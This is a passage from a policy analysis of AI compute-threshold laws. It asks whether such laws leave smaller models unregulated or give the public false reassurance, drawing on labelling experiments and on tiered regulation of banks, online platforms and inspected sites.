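In return, the FRONTIER Act goes further than SB 53 on frontier models themselves. Developers would have to report any loss of control, even if it hurt no one, and the largest developers would need a licensed outside body to assess their safeguards. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the order stated otherwise, the suspension would extend to later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer could not avoid it through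 distillation.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | State laws it would leave | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Laws specifically regulating the development of any AI model | General laws and rules on AI after its release | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July bill | New duties on any AI developer in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting | General laws; rules on use, minors and government purchases | None |
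| Trahan's November outline | Only laws less protective than the federal one | More protective laws | Full text not yet released |

The November outline would make the federal law a minimum. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by early December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but Trahan may go ahead without him when Democrats take control of the House in January. Under such a minimum, California could presumably require incident reports on small models. If a state law is stricter than the federal one on small models but laxer on large ones, the courts might have to decide whether it counts as more protective.

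### Is a federal law worth the trade?

Bullock opposes the June draft as written but would accept a version with narrower pre-emption, mainly because he thinks states can't regulate AI well. Illinois requires large developers to hire auditors but gives its officials no explicit power to write detailed rules for the auditors. Because the developers pay the auditors, he fears that auditors will compete to be the least demanding. A federal agency could license auditors and set minimum standards. The June draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models. Some of that money could go to testing uncovered models, which few states could afford to do themselves.

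Industry groups care more about uniform rules. At a debate in December, Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argued that conflicting state requirements are especially costly for small businesses and could drive some services out of certain states. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Fiefia, another panelist, wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and states to keep control of child safety, deepfakes and fraud. That division would work for many uncovered systems, but nobody would be responsible for a dangerous model just below the federal threshold.

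Opponents doubt that a federal regulator would act in the states' place. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called tying state lawmakers' hands "a generational mistake" in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had not yet read the whole FRONTIER Act, warned in *AI #179 Part 2* that if the Under Secretary chose not to enforce it, nobody could. That is an overstatement, because state attorneys general could opt in and sue developers for violations. But they could not write the minimum standards or license the auditors, so an inactive Under Secretary could still leave the law weak.

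For uncovered models, the most serious worry about thresholds is pre-emption. SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 specifically on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but it leaves the state free to regulate smaller models. The July bill would restrict the states themselves, so a state that later found a dangerous small model might be unable to respond with a reporting rule. This harm would come from the pre-emption clause rather than the threshold, since Congress could keep the federal duties above 10^26 operations and limit pre-emption to the same models.

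### Why counting laws does not settle the question

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites the group's tally of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Frontier laws may have kept that number from being higher by crowding out other AI legislation. Alternatively, the fight over SB 1047 and SB 53 may have taught legislators about AI and won support for further laws. Or rising public concern may have produced both frontier laws and other AI laws, with neither affecting the other.

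Suppose a state passes 10 laws a year on uncovered systems, then passes a frontier law, and in the following year passes 15. All three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Laws it would have passed anyway | Effect of the frontier law | Laws it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding out | 20 | −5 | 15 |
| Building support | 12 | +3 | 15 |
| Public concern alone | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The middle two columns decide the question, but nobody can observe what a state would have done without its frontier law.

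A tally also counts every law equally. Colorado's replacement act adds one to the 2026 count, although EPIC thinks it reduced protection. SB 690, a Californian privacy law, also adds one, although it removes people's right to sue over certain kinds of website tracking.

Some evidence suggests that public concern is a common cause. In an NBC exit poll at the November 2026 elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Prominent events can also prompt frontier bills directly. Bullock notes that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model moved Trahan to support a federal bill. Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026 without having a frontier statute like California's, so a state evidently does not need such a statute to start regulating other systems.

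Issues other than frontier models can also draw legislators' attention away from uncovered systems. In November 2026, much of Congress's work on technology concerned Nvidia's chip sales to China and the scandal around its chief executive. If Congress held fewer hearings on hiring software that month, the scandal would be a more likely reason than a compute threshold.

Comparing states would help, but states that worry more about AI are more likely to pass both frontier laws and other AI laws. This makes frontier laws appear to build support for other AI laws even if they have no effect. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing California with states where a frontier bill failed for reasons unrelated to local interest in regulating AI. Utah is a promising case because its bill had unanimous support in a House committee before the White House intervened. If Utah now passes more laws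 on chatbots and workplace software than similar states with a frontier law, that would be some evidence that frontier laws crowd out other AI laws, though one state is too few to be confident.

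## What experiments and surveys show about public perception

Newsom's warning about a false sense of security was a claim about what people believe, so counting laws cannot test it. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests it directly by telling only some participants about a threshold law before they judge an uncovered model. In the closest experiments, researchers labelled some news headlines or social media pictures and measured whether people then trusted the unlabelled ones more. This evidence is indirect, since a label on a headline differs from a legal tier in several ways, but it shows how people reason about unlabelled things.

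### Headlines without a warning

In the summer of 2017, Pennycook and colleagues showed 5,271 Americans 24 headlines each, half of them false. Some participants saw no warnings, while others saw a tag under six of the twelve false headlines saying that fact-checkers disputed them. The tag lowered a headline's perceived accuracy by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. Participants who saw warnings also rated the untagged headlines 0.011 higher than the other group rated the same headlines. This increase, called the implied truth effect, was very small (untagged false headlines rose from 0.220 to 0.229), but it was about a third as large as the effect of the warning. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing tag meant, 21.5 per cent answered that somebody had checked the headline and found it true.

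A second experiment used a much more obvious warning, the word FALSE stamped in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants said whether they would share each headline. One group also saw TRUE stamps on most of the true headlines.

| | No stamps | FALSE stamps only | FALSE and TRUE stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would share a false headline stamped FALSE | n/a | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| Would share a false headline with no stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
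| Thought unstamped headlines had passed a check | n/a | 38.3% | 16.0% |

The rise from 29.8 to 36.2 per cent is large enough to matter. However, participants were told that fact-checkers had examined three-quarters of the headlines. In the group with only FALSE stamps, 12 of the 20 unstamped headlines had therefore passed a check, so participants who assumed that an unstamped headline had passed were right more often than not. Under a threshold law, by contrast, nobody has checked the uncovered models.

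Whether such warnings do more harm than good overall depends on how many false headlines get one. If *t* is the share that do, the average change in belief in false headlines in the first experiment is

−0.032*t* + 0.011(1 − *t*)

which is above zero when *t* is less than about 26 per cent. The same calculation for sharing in the second experiment gives about 32 per cent. A frontier law covers a far smaller share of AI models than that, so if the pattern carried over, most of the law's effect on trust would fall on the models it leaves out.

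But Pennycook and colleagues note that the effect may shrink when people believe that most headlines go unchecked. If someone thinks a headline is as likely to be true as false, and that fact-checkers flag three-quarters of false headlines, seeing no warning should make them 80 per cent confident that it is true. If they think fact-checkers flag only one false headline in twenty, they should be only about 51 per cent confident. People who know how few models a threshold law covers therefore have little reason to draw any conclusion about a model from the fact that it isn't covered.

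Another experiment from 2017 found no implied truth effect. Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, showed nine headlines to most of their 2,994 American participants, some of whom saw "Disputed" or "Rated false" tags. The tags reduced belief in the headlines that carried them and had no detectable effect on the others. But each version of the experiment had only about 400 to 470 participants, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of one-hundredth of the scale. Clayton and colleagues conclude only that they found no evidence of large spillovers. They also found that a general warning about misleading news made people trust true headlines less. News about AI regulation might similarly make people more wary of all AI, including the models a law doesn't cover.

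### Pictures without an AI label

Laws and platforms now require labels on some AI-generated content, and researchers have tested whether these labels have the same effect. In an April 2025 experiment reported in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six of which had pictmade or altered with AI. In two of the three groups, three of those six carried a label. Labelling a picture reduced belief in the event it showed by about 0.27 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary). Belief in the unlabelled pictures rose by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much.

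Some of that rise was an improvement, because many unlabelled pictures were real photographs. For real photographs, the effect was 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1. For unlabelled AI pictures, where more trust is a mistake, it was 0.011, which was not statistically significant. Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small to show which kind of picture drove the result. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two much larger experiments, with 11,044 participants in total, in which labelling only some AI media also made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

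*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found no significant spillover to unlabelled headlines among 4,976 American and British participants. In one version of its first study, only half of the AI-written headlines had labels, which is the situation most likely to mislead people. In its second study, the estimated effect on unlabelled headlines was 0.04 points on a six-point scale, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.04 to 0.11. The effect in Pennycook's first experiment would be about 0.06 points on that scale, well inside the interval. This result rules out a large effect but is compatible with the small one that other researchers found.

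| Experiment | Participants | Mark on some items | Effect on unmarked items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, first | 5,271 | "Disputed" tag | Perceived accuracy up 0.011 on a 0–1 scale |
| Pennycook and colleagues, second | 1,568 | FALSE stamp | Sharing of false headlines up 6.4 percentage points |
| Clayton and colleagues | 2,994 | "Disputed" or "Rated false" tag | None detected |
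| Altay and Gilardi, second | About 3,000 | AI label | Up 0.04 on a six-point scale, not significant |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | 877 | AI label or "Misleading" | Perceived authenticity up 0.019 on a 0–1 scale |

Together, the experiments suggest a small effect that grows when the mark is hard to miss and people believe most items have been checked, but neither condition holds for compute thresholds.

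Another experiment is a better analogy, because it tested whether people treat a label about how a picture was made as evidence of whether the post is true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge posts that combined true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated pictures. When the AI pictures were labelled, participants correctly rejected 84.9 per cent of the false claims that came with them, compared with 82.1 per cent without labels. But they also rejected more true claims that came with AI pictures, and believed more false claims that came with human-made ones. Overall, labels made them slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

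The participants treated a label about origin as if it showed whether the content was true. Training compute also describes how something was made, so readers who learn that a model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations could make the same mistake and assume the figure shows that the model is safe. That assumption would be partly justified for some harms, as the earlier calculation of warranted reassurance showed, but not for discrimination.

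### A warning or a seal of approval

A legal tier is more ambiguous than a warning on a headline, which is negative. Legislators thought covered models dangerous enough to need special rules, but the developers of those models also have to follow the rules. People who focus on the danger should therefore trust uncovered models more by comparison, while people who focus on the rules should trust them less.

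In the latter case, a threshold law might make people more suspicious of uncovered models, the opposite of what Newsom feared. In Pennycook's second experiment, people were less willing to share unstamped false headlines when other headlines were stamped TRUE (26.9 per cent, compared with 29.8 per cent when there were no stamps at all). Similarly, if the developers of covered models advertise their safety frameworks and audits, customers may start to ask why a smaller model has neither.

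People also have to know that there are two categories. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) recounts an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, who showed people Airbnb profiles written by humans and told some participants that AI had written them. Being told this reduced trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. A customer who has never heard of covered models would probably not think about whether a chatbot runs on one.

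The notice suggested earlier would tell people that nobody has assessed an uncovered system. American dietary supplements already carry a similar notice. A label that claims, for example, that a product supports the immune system must also carry a statement that the Food and Drug Administration has not evaluated the claim.

One of the AI-label studies suggests that people may overlook such a notice, or forget it by the time they decide whether to trust the system. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image. Afterwards, participants remembered poorly where the picture had come from, and many thought the real photograph was synthetic. Labels did little to correct these mistakes.

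Clear wording would help readers interpret a label. Altay and Gilardi found that people who saw an unexplained AI label assumed that AI had written the whole article. When the researchers explained that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft, the label no longer reduced trust significantly. A specific statement such as "No government body has tested this system" would leave readers much less to guess than a bare phrase such as "not a frontier model".

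### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out other concerns?

Threshold laws mostly address catastrophes, so critics also worry that they lead the public to ignore the everyday harms of smaller systems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a closely related idea in three experiments with 10,800 participants, most American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, others read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated several risks.

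Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points.

In the second experiment, however, the catastrophe headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses (p = 0.051). In the third experiment, which was larger and repeated the question, the perceived impact rose by 0.11 points, which was not significant either. The drop in the second experiment was therefore probably due to chance, though a small distraction effect remains possible.

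In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) similarly report that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise public concern, while messages about extinction have not mobilised people for long. Some of these researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI. If their findings are right, the public already largely recognises that a companion chatbot or a hiring program can do harm, regardless of which systems a frontier law covers.

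This is good evidence against one version of the worry, but the experiments tested news stories about risk, and a law might affect people differently. A story about catastrophe could raise concern about AI in general, while a story about a new law could lower it by suggesting that somebody is dealing with the problem.

Participants could also rate every risk as serious, whereas a regulator with 100 review-days has to divide them between systems. Hoes and Gilardi's results are therefore little help in judging whether officials neglect uncovered systems. In comments published by the University of Zurich, Hoes drew a suitably narrow conclusion, saying that debate about long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

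### What people believe about the rules

Newsom feared that people would hear about a law and conclude that the state had AI under control. That mistake is simpler than the implied truth effect because people can make it without knowing about tiers. People who know that a law exists but not what it covers are the most likely to make it.

Some survey evidence suggests that laws could have this effect. Europeans surveyed for *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (2023) were asked what would make them trust AI more, and laws passed by national authorities were among the top answers, along with education and clear communication from providers. Respondents also rated their own knowledge of AI as low, so a narrow law could reassure them about systems it doesn't cover. But they were predicting their reaction to laws in general, before the EU had adopted the AI Act, and people are often poor at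 predicting what will change their minds.

In experiments, AI labels have mostly failed to shift such general attitudes. Altay and Gilardi found that seeing labelled headlines changed neither trust in the news nor attitudes to AI. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) likewise found that a label made people doubt the labelled article without making them more concerned about misinformation online. If a label people see directly doesn't change their broader views, a law they read about once may not change them much either. But a law gets repeated news coverage, which these short experiments could not reproduce.

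Surveys of trust and support for regulation can't easily separate cause from effect. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) examined whether Americans' trust in government, AI companies and AI itself predicted their support for slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems. If people who trust the government were less supportive of a ban, that could be because existing laws make them feel safe, or because they already trusted the government before any AI law existed.

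In the November 2026 exit poll, held ten months after California's frontier law took effect, AI mattered enough to voters that general complacency looks unlikely. But voters can be anxious about AI as a whole and still assume that somebody inspects the small systems they use at work.

Two survey questions would be more useful than another measure of general concern: whether people have heard of any law on advanced AI models, and whether they think an official must approve a chatbot or a hiring program before its release. None of the three state frontier laws requires official approval, even for covered models, so anyone who answers yes to the second question because of those laws is wrong about covered and uncovered models alike. A poll that asked only about small models would make this misunderstanding of the whole law look like a result of the threshold.

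### From headlines to compute thresholds

For the implied truth effect to apply to an AI model, a person must have heard of the threshold law, know that the model is not covered, and conclude from this that somebody has checked it or found it safe. In the headline experiments, the researchers met the first two conditions by showing participants the marks. Both are hard to meet outside a laboratory. Chatbots don't display their legal tier, and most leading companies keep their training compute secret, so even an expert often couldn't tell which tier a model is in.

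Suppose that 10 per cent of adults have heard of a frontier law, and that a fifth of those know that some product they use falls outside it. If 38 per cent of that group assume somebody has checked the product, the share who did so in Pennycook's second experiment, the result is

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.38 ≈ 0.008

or fewer than one adult in a hundred. For the simpler mistake of thinking that a law exists and so all AI is under control, the middle step drops out and the figure is about 4 per cent. Both of the first two numbers are guesses, but they would have to be much higher for many ordinary users to be misled.

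The effect could be stronger among the few people who pay attention to the rules. Suppose a hospital is choosing software to summarise patients' notes, and a supplier truthfully states that its model is below the frontier threshold. The hospital's buyer might take this as a low risk rating, much as Höltervennhoff's participants took a missing AI label as a sign that a claim was true. That mistake could affect thousands of patients. Journalists could spread a similar misunderstanding by reporting that a state now has an AI safety law without explaining which models it covers. A legislator misled by such a report might see less need for another bill.

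Professionals may also be harder to mislead than the paid survey participants in these studies, since they have more time, more at stake and sometimes legal advice. Pawelczyk and colleagues found no sign that the spillover was weaker among people with better internet skills or more education. But their subgroups were small, and judging Instagram posts isn't much like buying hospital software.

### How to test the claim directly

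A researcher could randomly assign participants to read one of five short texts, then ask them all about the same four products: a leading chatbot above the compute threshold and three products below it (a small open-weight model, a companion chatbot and a hiring program).

| Group | What participants read |
|---|---|
| No law | A neutral news story about AI |
| Law, scope unstated | A story about a new state law on AI safety |
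| Law, scope explained | The same story, adding that the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Notice | As above, with a notice on each uncovered product that nobody has assessed it under the law |
| Broad law | A story about a safety law that covers models of every size |

Participants would say how likely each product is to help somebody build a weapon or to treat people unfairly, and whether the law requires anyone to check it. The answers about the law matter most because they are either right or wrong, whereas participants might be justified in feeling somewhat reassured about weapons.

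If people who read about the law without being told its scope made that error more often than people who read the neutral story, that would be the first direct evidence for Newsom's argument. If their answers also resembled those of the group that read about the broad law, they would have mistaken a narrow law for a general one. Better reporting would be enough if explaining the scope in the story eliminated the error, but if only the notice eliminated it, legislators would have a reason to require one.

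The experiment should also ask participants to divide 100 inspection days among the four products. Unlike the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's studies, this forces participants to choose between products, so it would show whether hearing about a frontier law leads them to give fewer days to the uncovered ones.

Studying spillover takes far more participants than studying the question about checking. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports that labels reduced belief in the posts that carried them by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. A spillover a fifth to a third as large would be between 0.04 and 0.08. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.057, the size that Pawelczyk and colleagues found, a simple comparison of two groups needs about 4,800 people in each, or 24,000 for all five groups. Asking each person about several products reduces this somewhat.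 For the question about checking, about 290 people in each group would be enough if the share making the error rose from 20 to 30 per cent.

A second version should recruit people who buy software for hospitals, schools and companies, along with journalists and legislators' staff. They could decide how many hours of testing to demand from each of two suppliers whose systems differ only in whether the underlying model is covered, instead of rating products. Such people are hard to recruit in large numbers, so this version could detect only large effects, but those are the most likely to change what gets bought or inspected.

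New York's frontier law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also offers a chance to measure the effect outside a laboratory. A polling firm could ask the questions about checking in New York and in a neighbouring state without such a law, both before and after that date. If the mistaken belief grew faster in New York, the law or the publicity around it would be a likely cause. If few New Yorkers had heard of the law even after it took effect, it would be unlikely to have reassured many of them.

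## Evidence from tiered regulation of banks, online platforms and other fields

No AI threshold law has been in force long enough to show much about what happens to models below the threshold. Regulators of banks and medical devices have sorted firms or products into tiers for decades, and British regulators have recently started doing the same with websites. American bank supervision is the closest parallel, because it also sorts by size and one large bank collapsed soon after moving up from a lower tier.

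### Silicon Valley Bank

American law ties many rules to a bank's total assets. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* lists a long series of these thresholds. For instance, auditing rules tighten at $500 million and again at $1 billion, and banks below $5 billion file simpler quarterly reports. According to the Kansas City Fed's *How Should Bank Supervision and Regulation Be Tailored*, regulators use size because larger banks generally do more damage when they fail, though the exact cut-offs can be subjective.

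After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter standards on banks with more than $50 billion in assets. They had to hold more capital and more assets they could sell quickly, and undergo stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in an imagined recession. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve, the central bank, apply stricter standards from $100 billion, which it did in a milder form. The Fed also raised its own threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion.

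Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. It was above the old threshold for closer supervision but, at first, below the new one. The Federal Reserve's own review, published in April 2023, found that raising the threshold had delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. About 8 people supervised the bank until early 2021, when the Fed set up a team of 20. While the bank was growing fast, scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40 per cent between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic.

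Supervisors in the lower tier also had less suitable methods. They commonly measured how much of a bank's funding came from core deposits, which are usually stable. SVB looked safe on this measure, although its deposits were concentrated in large, uninsured accounts whose owners had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

SVB kept its good ratings when it moved into the upper tier. The review found that they "set the default view" of SVB as a solid firm and made downgrades harder. In November 2021 the new team found six foundational problems with how the bank managed its cash. But the bank had received a satisfactory rating that July, and staff questioned whether it was reasonable to issue a new one so soon. The first downgrade came in August 2022. This is the best documented case of something like false reassurance among professionals, though it differs from Newsom's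 fear that people would believe in a check that never took place. SVB's earlier supervisors had made a light check, and their successors relied on it too much.

Stricter rules were also slow to take effect. SVB crossed $100 billion in assets in June 2021, but its first supervisory stress test was not due until 2024. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew over $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of March 10. The collapse cost about $16 billion, according to PYMNTS's *SVB’s Collapse Cost $16 Billion, and Fed’s Watchdog Wants to Know Why*.

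If the pre-2019 rules had still applied, SVB would have been about 9 per cent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022, and about 17 per cent short two months later. But the Fed calculated these figures for a bank that had not faced those rules. Under them, SVB might have held different assets or stayed small enough to avoid some of the requirements. A Federal Reserve summary says that higher requirements would probably have made the bank more resilient but "may not have prevented the firm's failure".

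### The dispute over the 2018 changes

The 2023 review listed four causes: bad management, supervisors' underestimation of the problems, their slowness to act, and the combination of weaker rules and a less assertive style of supervision. Senators later went further in a letter to the Fed, calling the loosening of rules for banks with between $50 billion and $250 billion in assets "a key contributing cause" (Senate Banking Committee's *Letter to Bowman re SVB analysis*).

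Others blame the supervisors. *A Tale Of 2 SVB Reports* (Law360, 2023), a law firm's commentary, argues that the Fed's inspector general was much harder on the supervisors than the Fed's own review had been. In its reading, the inspector general blamed the revised thresholds for the staff's deficiencies only for the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets.

The Fed has since hired the consultancy Starling to do another review, because internal staff had written the first one quickly and with a limited scope (Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*). NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports the preliminary findings, as summarised by Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision. Starling found that supervisors knew or should have known about the main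 weaknesses by March 2022, but held back because they thought inaction was safer than a mistake and were unsure who had the authority to decide. It concluded that the 2018 changes did not cause the delays. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the review appeared to "rewrite history", and had earlier objected to Starling's links with Randal Quarles, who ran Fed supervision when the rules changed. Campbell's *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (2026) describes the preliminary report as an assessment of three earlier government reviews, so it may not contain much new evidence.

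The record of warnings to SVB is disputed. Bowman said in October that SVB received 54 formal warnings between 2019 and its failure, none of which addressed its core financial risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. But the 2023 review lists six warnings about liquidity and one about interest-rate risk. Bowman may think those warnings dealt with the bank's procedures rather than the risks themselves.

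The competing accounts concern different years, so they are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests. By March 2022 SVB was above the threshold and had a supervisory team of 20, so the threshold can explain the slow response only indirectly, through the inherited rating and the long transition periods. The threshold's direct effect came earlier, while the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. This is the only period for which even the Law360 commentary partly blames the threshold, and it is also when SVB's position was most like that of an uncovered AI model.

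Displacement is harder to establish, because the published figures don't show whether the hours cut from SVB's supervision went to larger banks. Some of the fall in hours spent supervising SVB may simply reflect a general shortage of supervisors. Between 2016 and 2022, bank assets grew by 37 per cent while the number of Fed supervisors fell by 3 per cent, which left about 29 per cent fewer supervisors per dollar of assets.

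### Banks that stop just short

Economists can measure how many banks limit their growth to avoid stricter rules. The number of banks should change smoothly around a size threshold if the threshold has no effect, so an unusually large number just below it suggests that some banks are avoiding the rules.

Dodd-Frank introduced annual stress tests and a cap on debit-card fees at a threshold of $10 billion in assets. Liberty Street Economics (2016), a New York Fed blog, examined banks with assets between $9 billion and $11 billion. According to The M Report, 48 per cent of the quarterly observations were below that threshold in the five years before the law, and 77 per cent in the five years after it. Banks between $7 billion and $9 billion showed no such shift, so a general change in the industry is an unlikely explanation. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around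 the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, also found that banks just below the law's thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly.

The 2018 law then allowed a better test, because it led regulators to remove one threshold and set others. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) compares bank sizes before and after the change, using data from 2016 to 2023. After the $50 billion threshold was removed, the cluster of banks below it faded and upward crossings of $50 billion roughly doubled. A new cluster appeared below $100 billion, and a weaker one below $250 billion. But banks still crossed the new thresholds, and five grew past $100 billion under the new system, compared with four before it. A consultant quoted in The M Report thought banks near $10 billion were delaying the crossing while they prepared for it rather than avoiding it for good.

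Firms seem to avoid regulatory thresholds even when crossing them costs little. The Cleveland Fed cites an estimate that a bank just above $50 billion in assets paid about $4 million a year to comply with Dodd-Frank, and that about $1 million of this was due to the $50 billion threshold. That $1 million is 0.002 per cent of the bank's assets, yet banks clustered below the threshold. If AI developers respond similarly, even light duties could lead some to train models just below a compute threshold. Their response may well be stronger, since using less compute also saves them money.

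Nobody outside the industry could do the same study for AI. Banks report their assets to regulators every quarter, but outside estimates of training compute are too rough to reveal a cluster just below 10^26 operations. A regulator that collected exact figures from developers above and below that threshold could easily check for one.

### Large platforms and "small but risky" ones

The EU's Digital Services Act sorts online platforms and search engines by number of users. A service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, counts as very large. It must assess and reduce the risks it poses to society and pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission supervises these duties. National authorities oversee most smaller services, which must still explain decisions to remove posts and let people report illegal content.

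This division should limit displacement, since a long Commission case against a large platform needn't occupy a national authority's staff. There is little evidence yet on whether it does. The Commission fined the social network X, a very large platform, €120 million in December 2025 (Slaughter and May, *Lessons in online safety*), but that doesn't show how closely regulators watch small platforms.

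Britain's Online Safety Act has produced more evidence, because critics raised the problem of small services while Parliament was still debating the bill. Every service within the law's scope must protect users from illegal content and, where relevant, protect children (Ofcom's *Categorisation research and advice*). Ofcom, the communications regulator, places a few services in categories with further duties. Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation* gives the criteria:

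| Category | Monthly UK users | Other condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 34 million | Recommends content to users |
| 1 (alternative) | More than 7 million | Recommends content and lets users share others' posts |
| 2A | More than 7 million | Search service, with some exemptions |
| 2B | More than 3 million | Direct messages between users |

British law already places one AI product, ChatGPT Search, in an upper tier (Category 2A) because of its popularity, regardless of its training compute.

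The dispute concerns Category 1. Its duties include giving adults tools to filter out legal but harmful material, such as posts that encourage suicide or eating disorders. According to *Categorisation of services in the Online Safety Act*, these became the only extra protection left for adults after the government dropped broader provisions in 2022. Many in Parliament worried that a threshold based on size alone would exclude small forums devoted to such material. The government gave way and amended the bill so that Ofcom could consider size or functionality. Ofcom did not use that freedom in its advice, and both versions of Category 1 require millions of users.

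This is a coverage gap in the strict sense. The law aims to protect adults from this material, but a forum with a few thousand users can carry it in its most concentrated form without having to offer those users the Category 1 tools. Legislators foresaw this gap and gave the regulator the power to close it.

In September 2024 the responsible minister, Peter Kyle, wrote to Ofcom about services that are "small but risky". Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, replied that it had set up a dedicated taskforce to supervise them (Dawes, 2024, *Letter from Dame Melanie Dawes to the Secretary of State*). According to Mondaq's *Small but risky services under the Online Safety Act*, Ofcom also promised safety codes that vary with risk and quick enforcement against small services that pose serious dangers. It planned a gentler approach for small, low-risk services, usually giving them a chance to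 fix a problem before taking formal action.

After the taskforce was set up, Ofcom demanded risk assessments in March 2025 from small but risky sites as well as large platforms (Ofcom's *Enforcing the Online Safety Act* (2025)). By October it had opened 21 investigations into the providers of 69 sites and apps, and some file-sharing services had begun to detect child sexual abuse material automatically (SCL's *Ofcom issues update on Online Safety Act investigations* (2025)). Its later penalties included a £1.35 million fine for 8579 LLC, which had failed to put effective age checks on its adult services. Ofcom closed other cases when the provider took steps to leave the British market (Ofcom's *Online Safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026)).

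It is hard to tell how much effort this took. When asked under freedom of information law how many people worked on the taskforce, Ofcom said that staffing varied with need and that members came from teams across the organisation (Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2025)). This arrangement may be sensible, but it leaves outsiders without the staffing data needed to detect displacement.

Results for users are less encouraging. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* reports that Ofcom found no significant change in the nine months after the children's duties began and called this "concerning". In tests of traditional and AI search tools, about a fifth of searches for pornography still returned links to sites with no apparent age checks or block on British users. Legal duties and a willing regulator have not been enough to make every small site comply.

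It is too early to draw a firmer conclusion about the tiers themselves. A court challenge by the foundation behind Wikipedia delayed the register of categorised services until July 2026, and the most important Category 1 duties won't apply until Ofcom finishes its codes, which it has promised by mid-2027. Ofcom therefore enforced the basic duties for more than a year without an upper tier to supervise. If it now investigates fewer small services while it works on the large platforms, that would be better evidence of displacement than any available from AI. If it gives small services more attention, that would be evidence against displacement.

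### Sites that inspectors rate as low-risk

Environmental, food and workplace inspectors have long had more sites than they can visit, so many visit the riskiest most often. Julia Black and Robert Baldwin examined what happens to the others in two 2012 papers, *When risk-based regulation aims low*. In the first, they note that regulators tend to concentrate on high risks, at least initially, although low-risk sites and activities usually make up most of what they regulate.

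Suppose, for example, that an agency oversees 50 high-risk sites, of which 30 per cent break the rules, and 950 low-risk sites, of which 3 per cent do. Inspectors are ten times as likely to find a violation at a high-risk site, but the high-risk group contains only 15 violators, while the low-risk group contains about 28. The agency is right to visit high-risk sites more often, but even if it finds every violator among them, it should not assume that it has found most of the violators overall.

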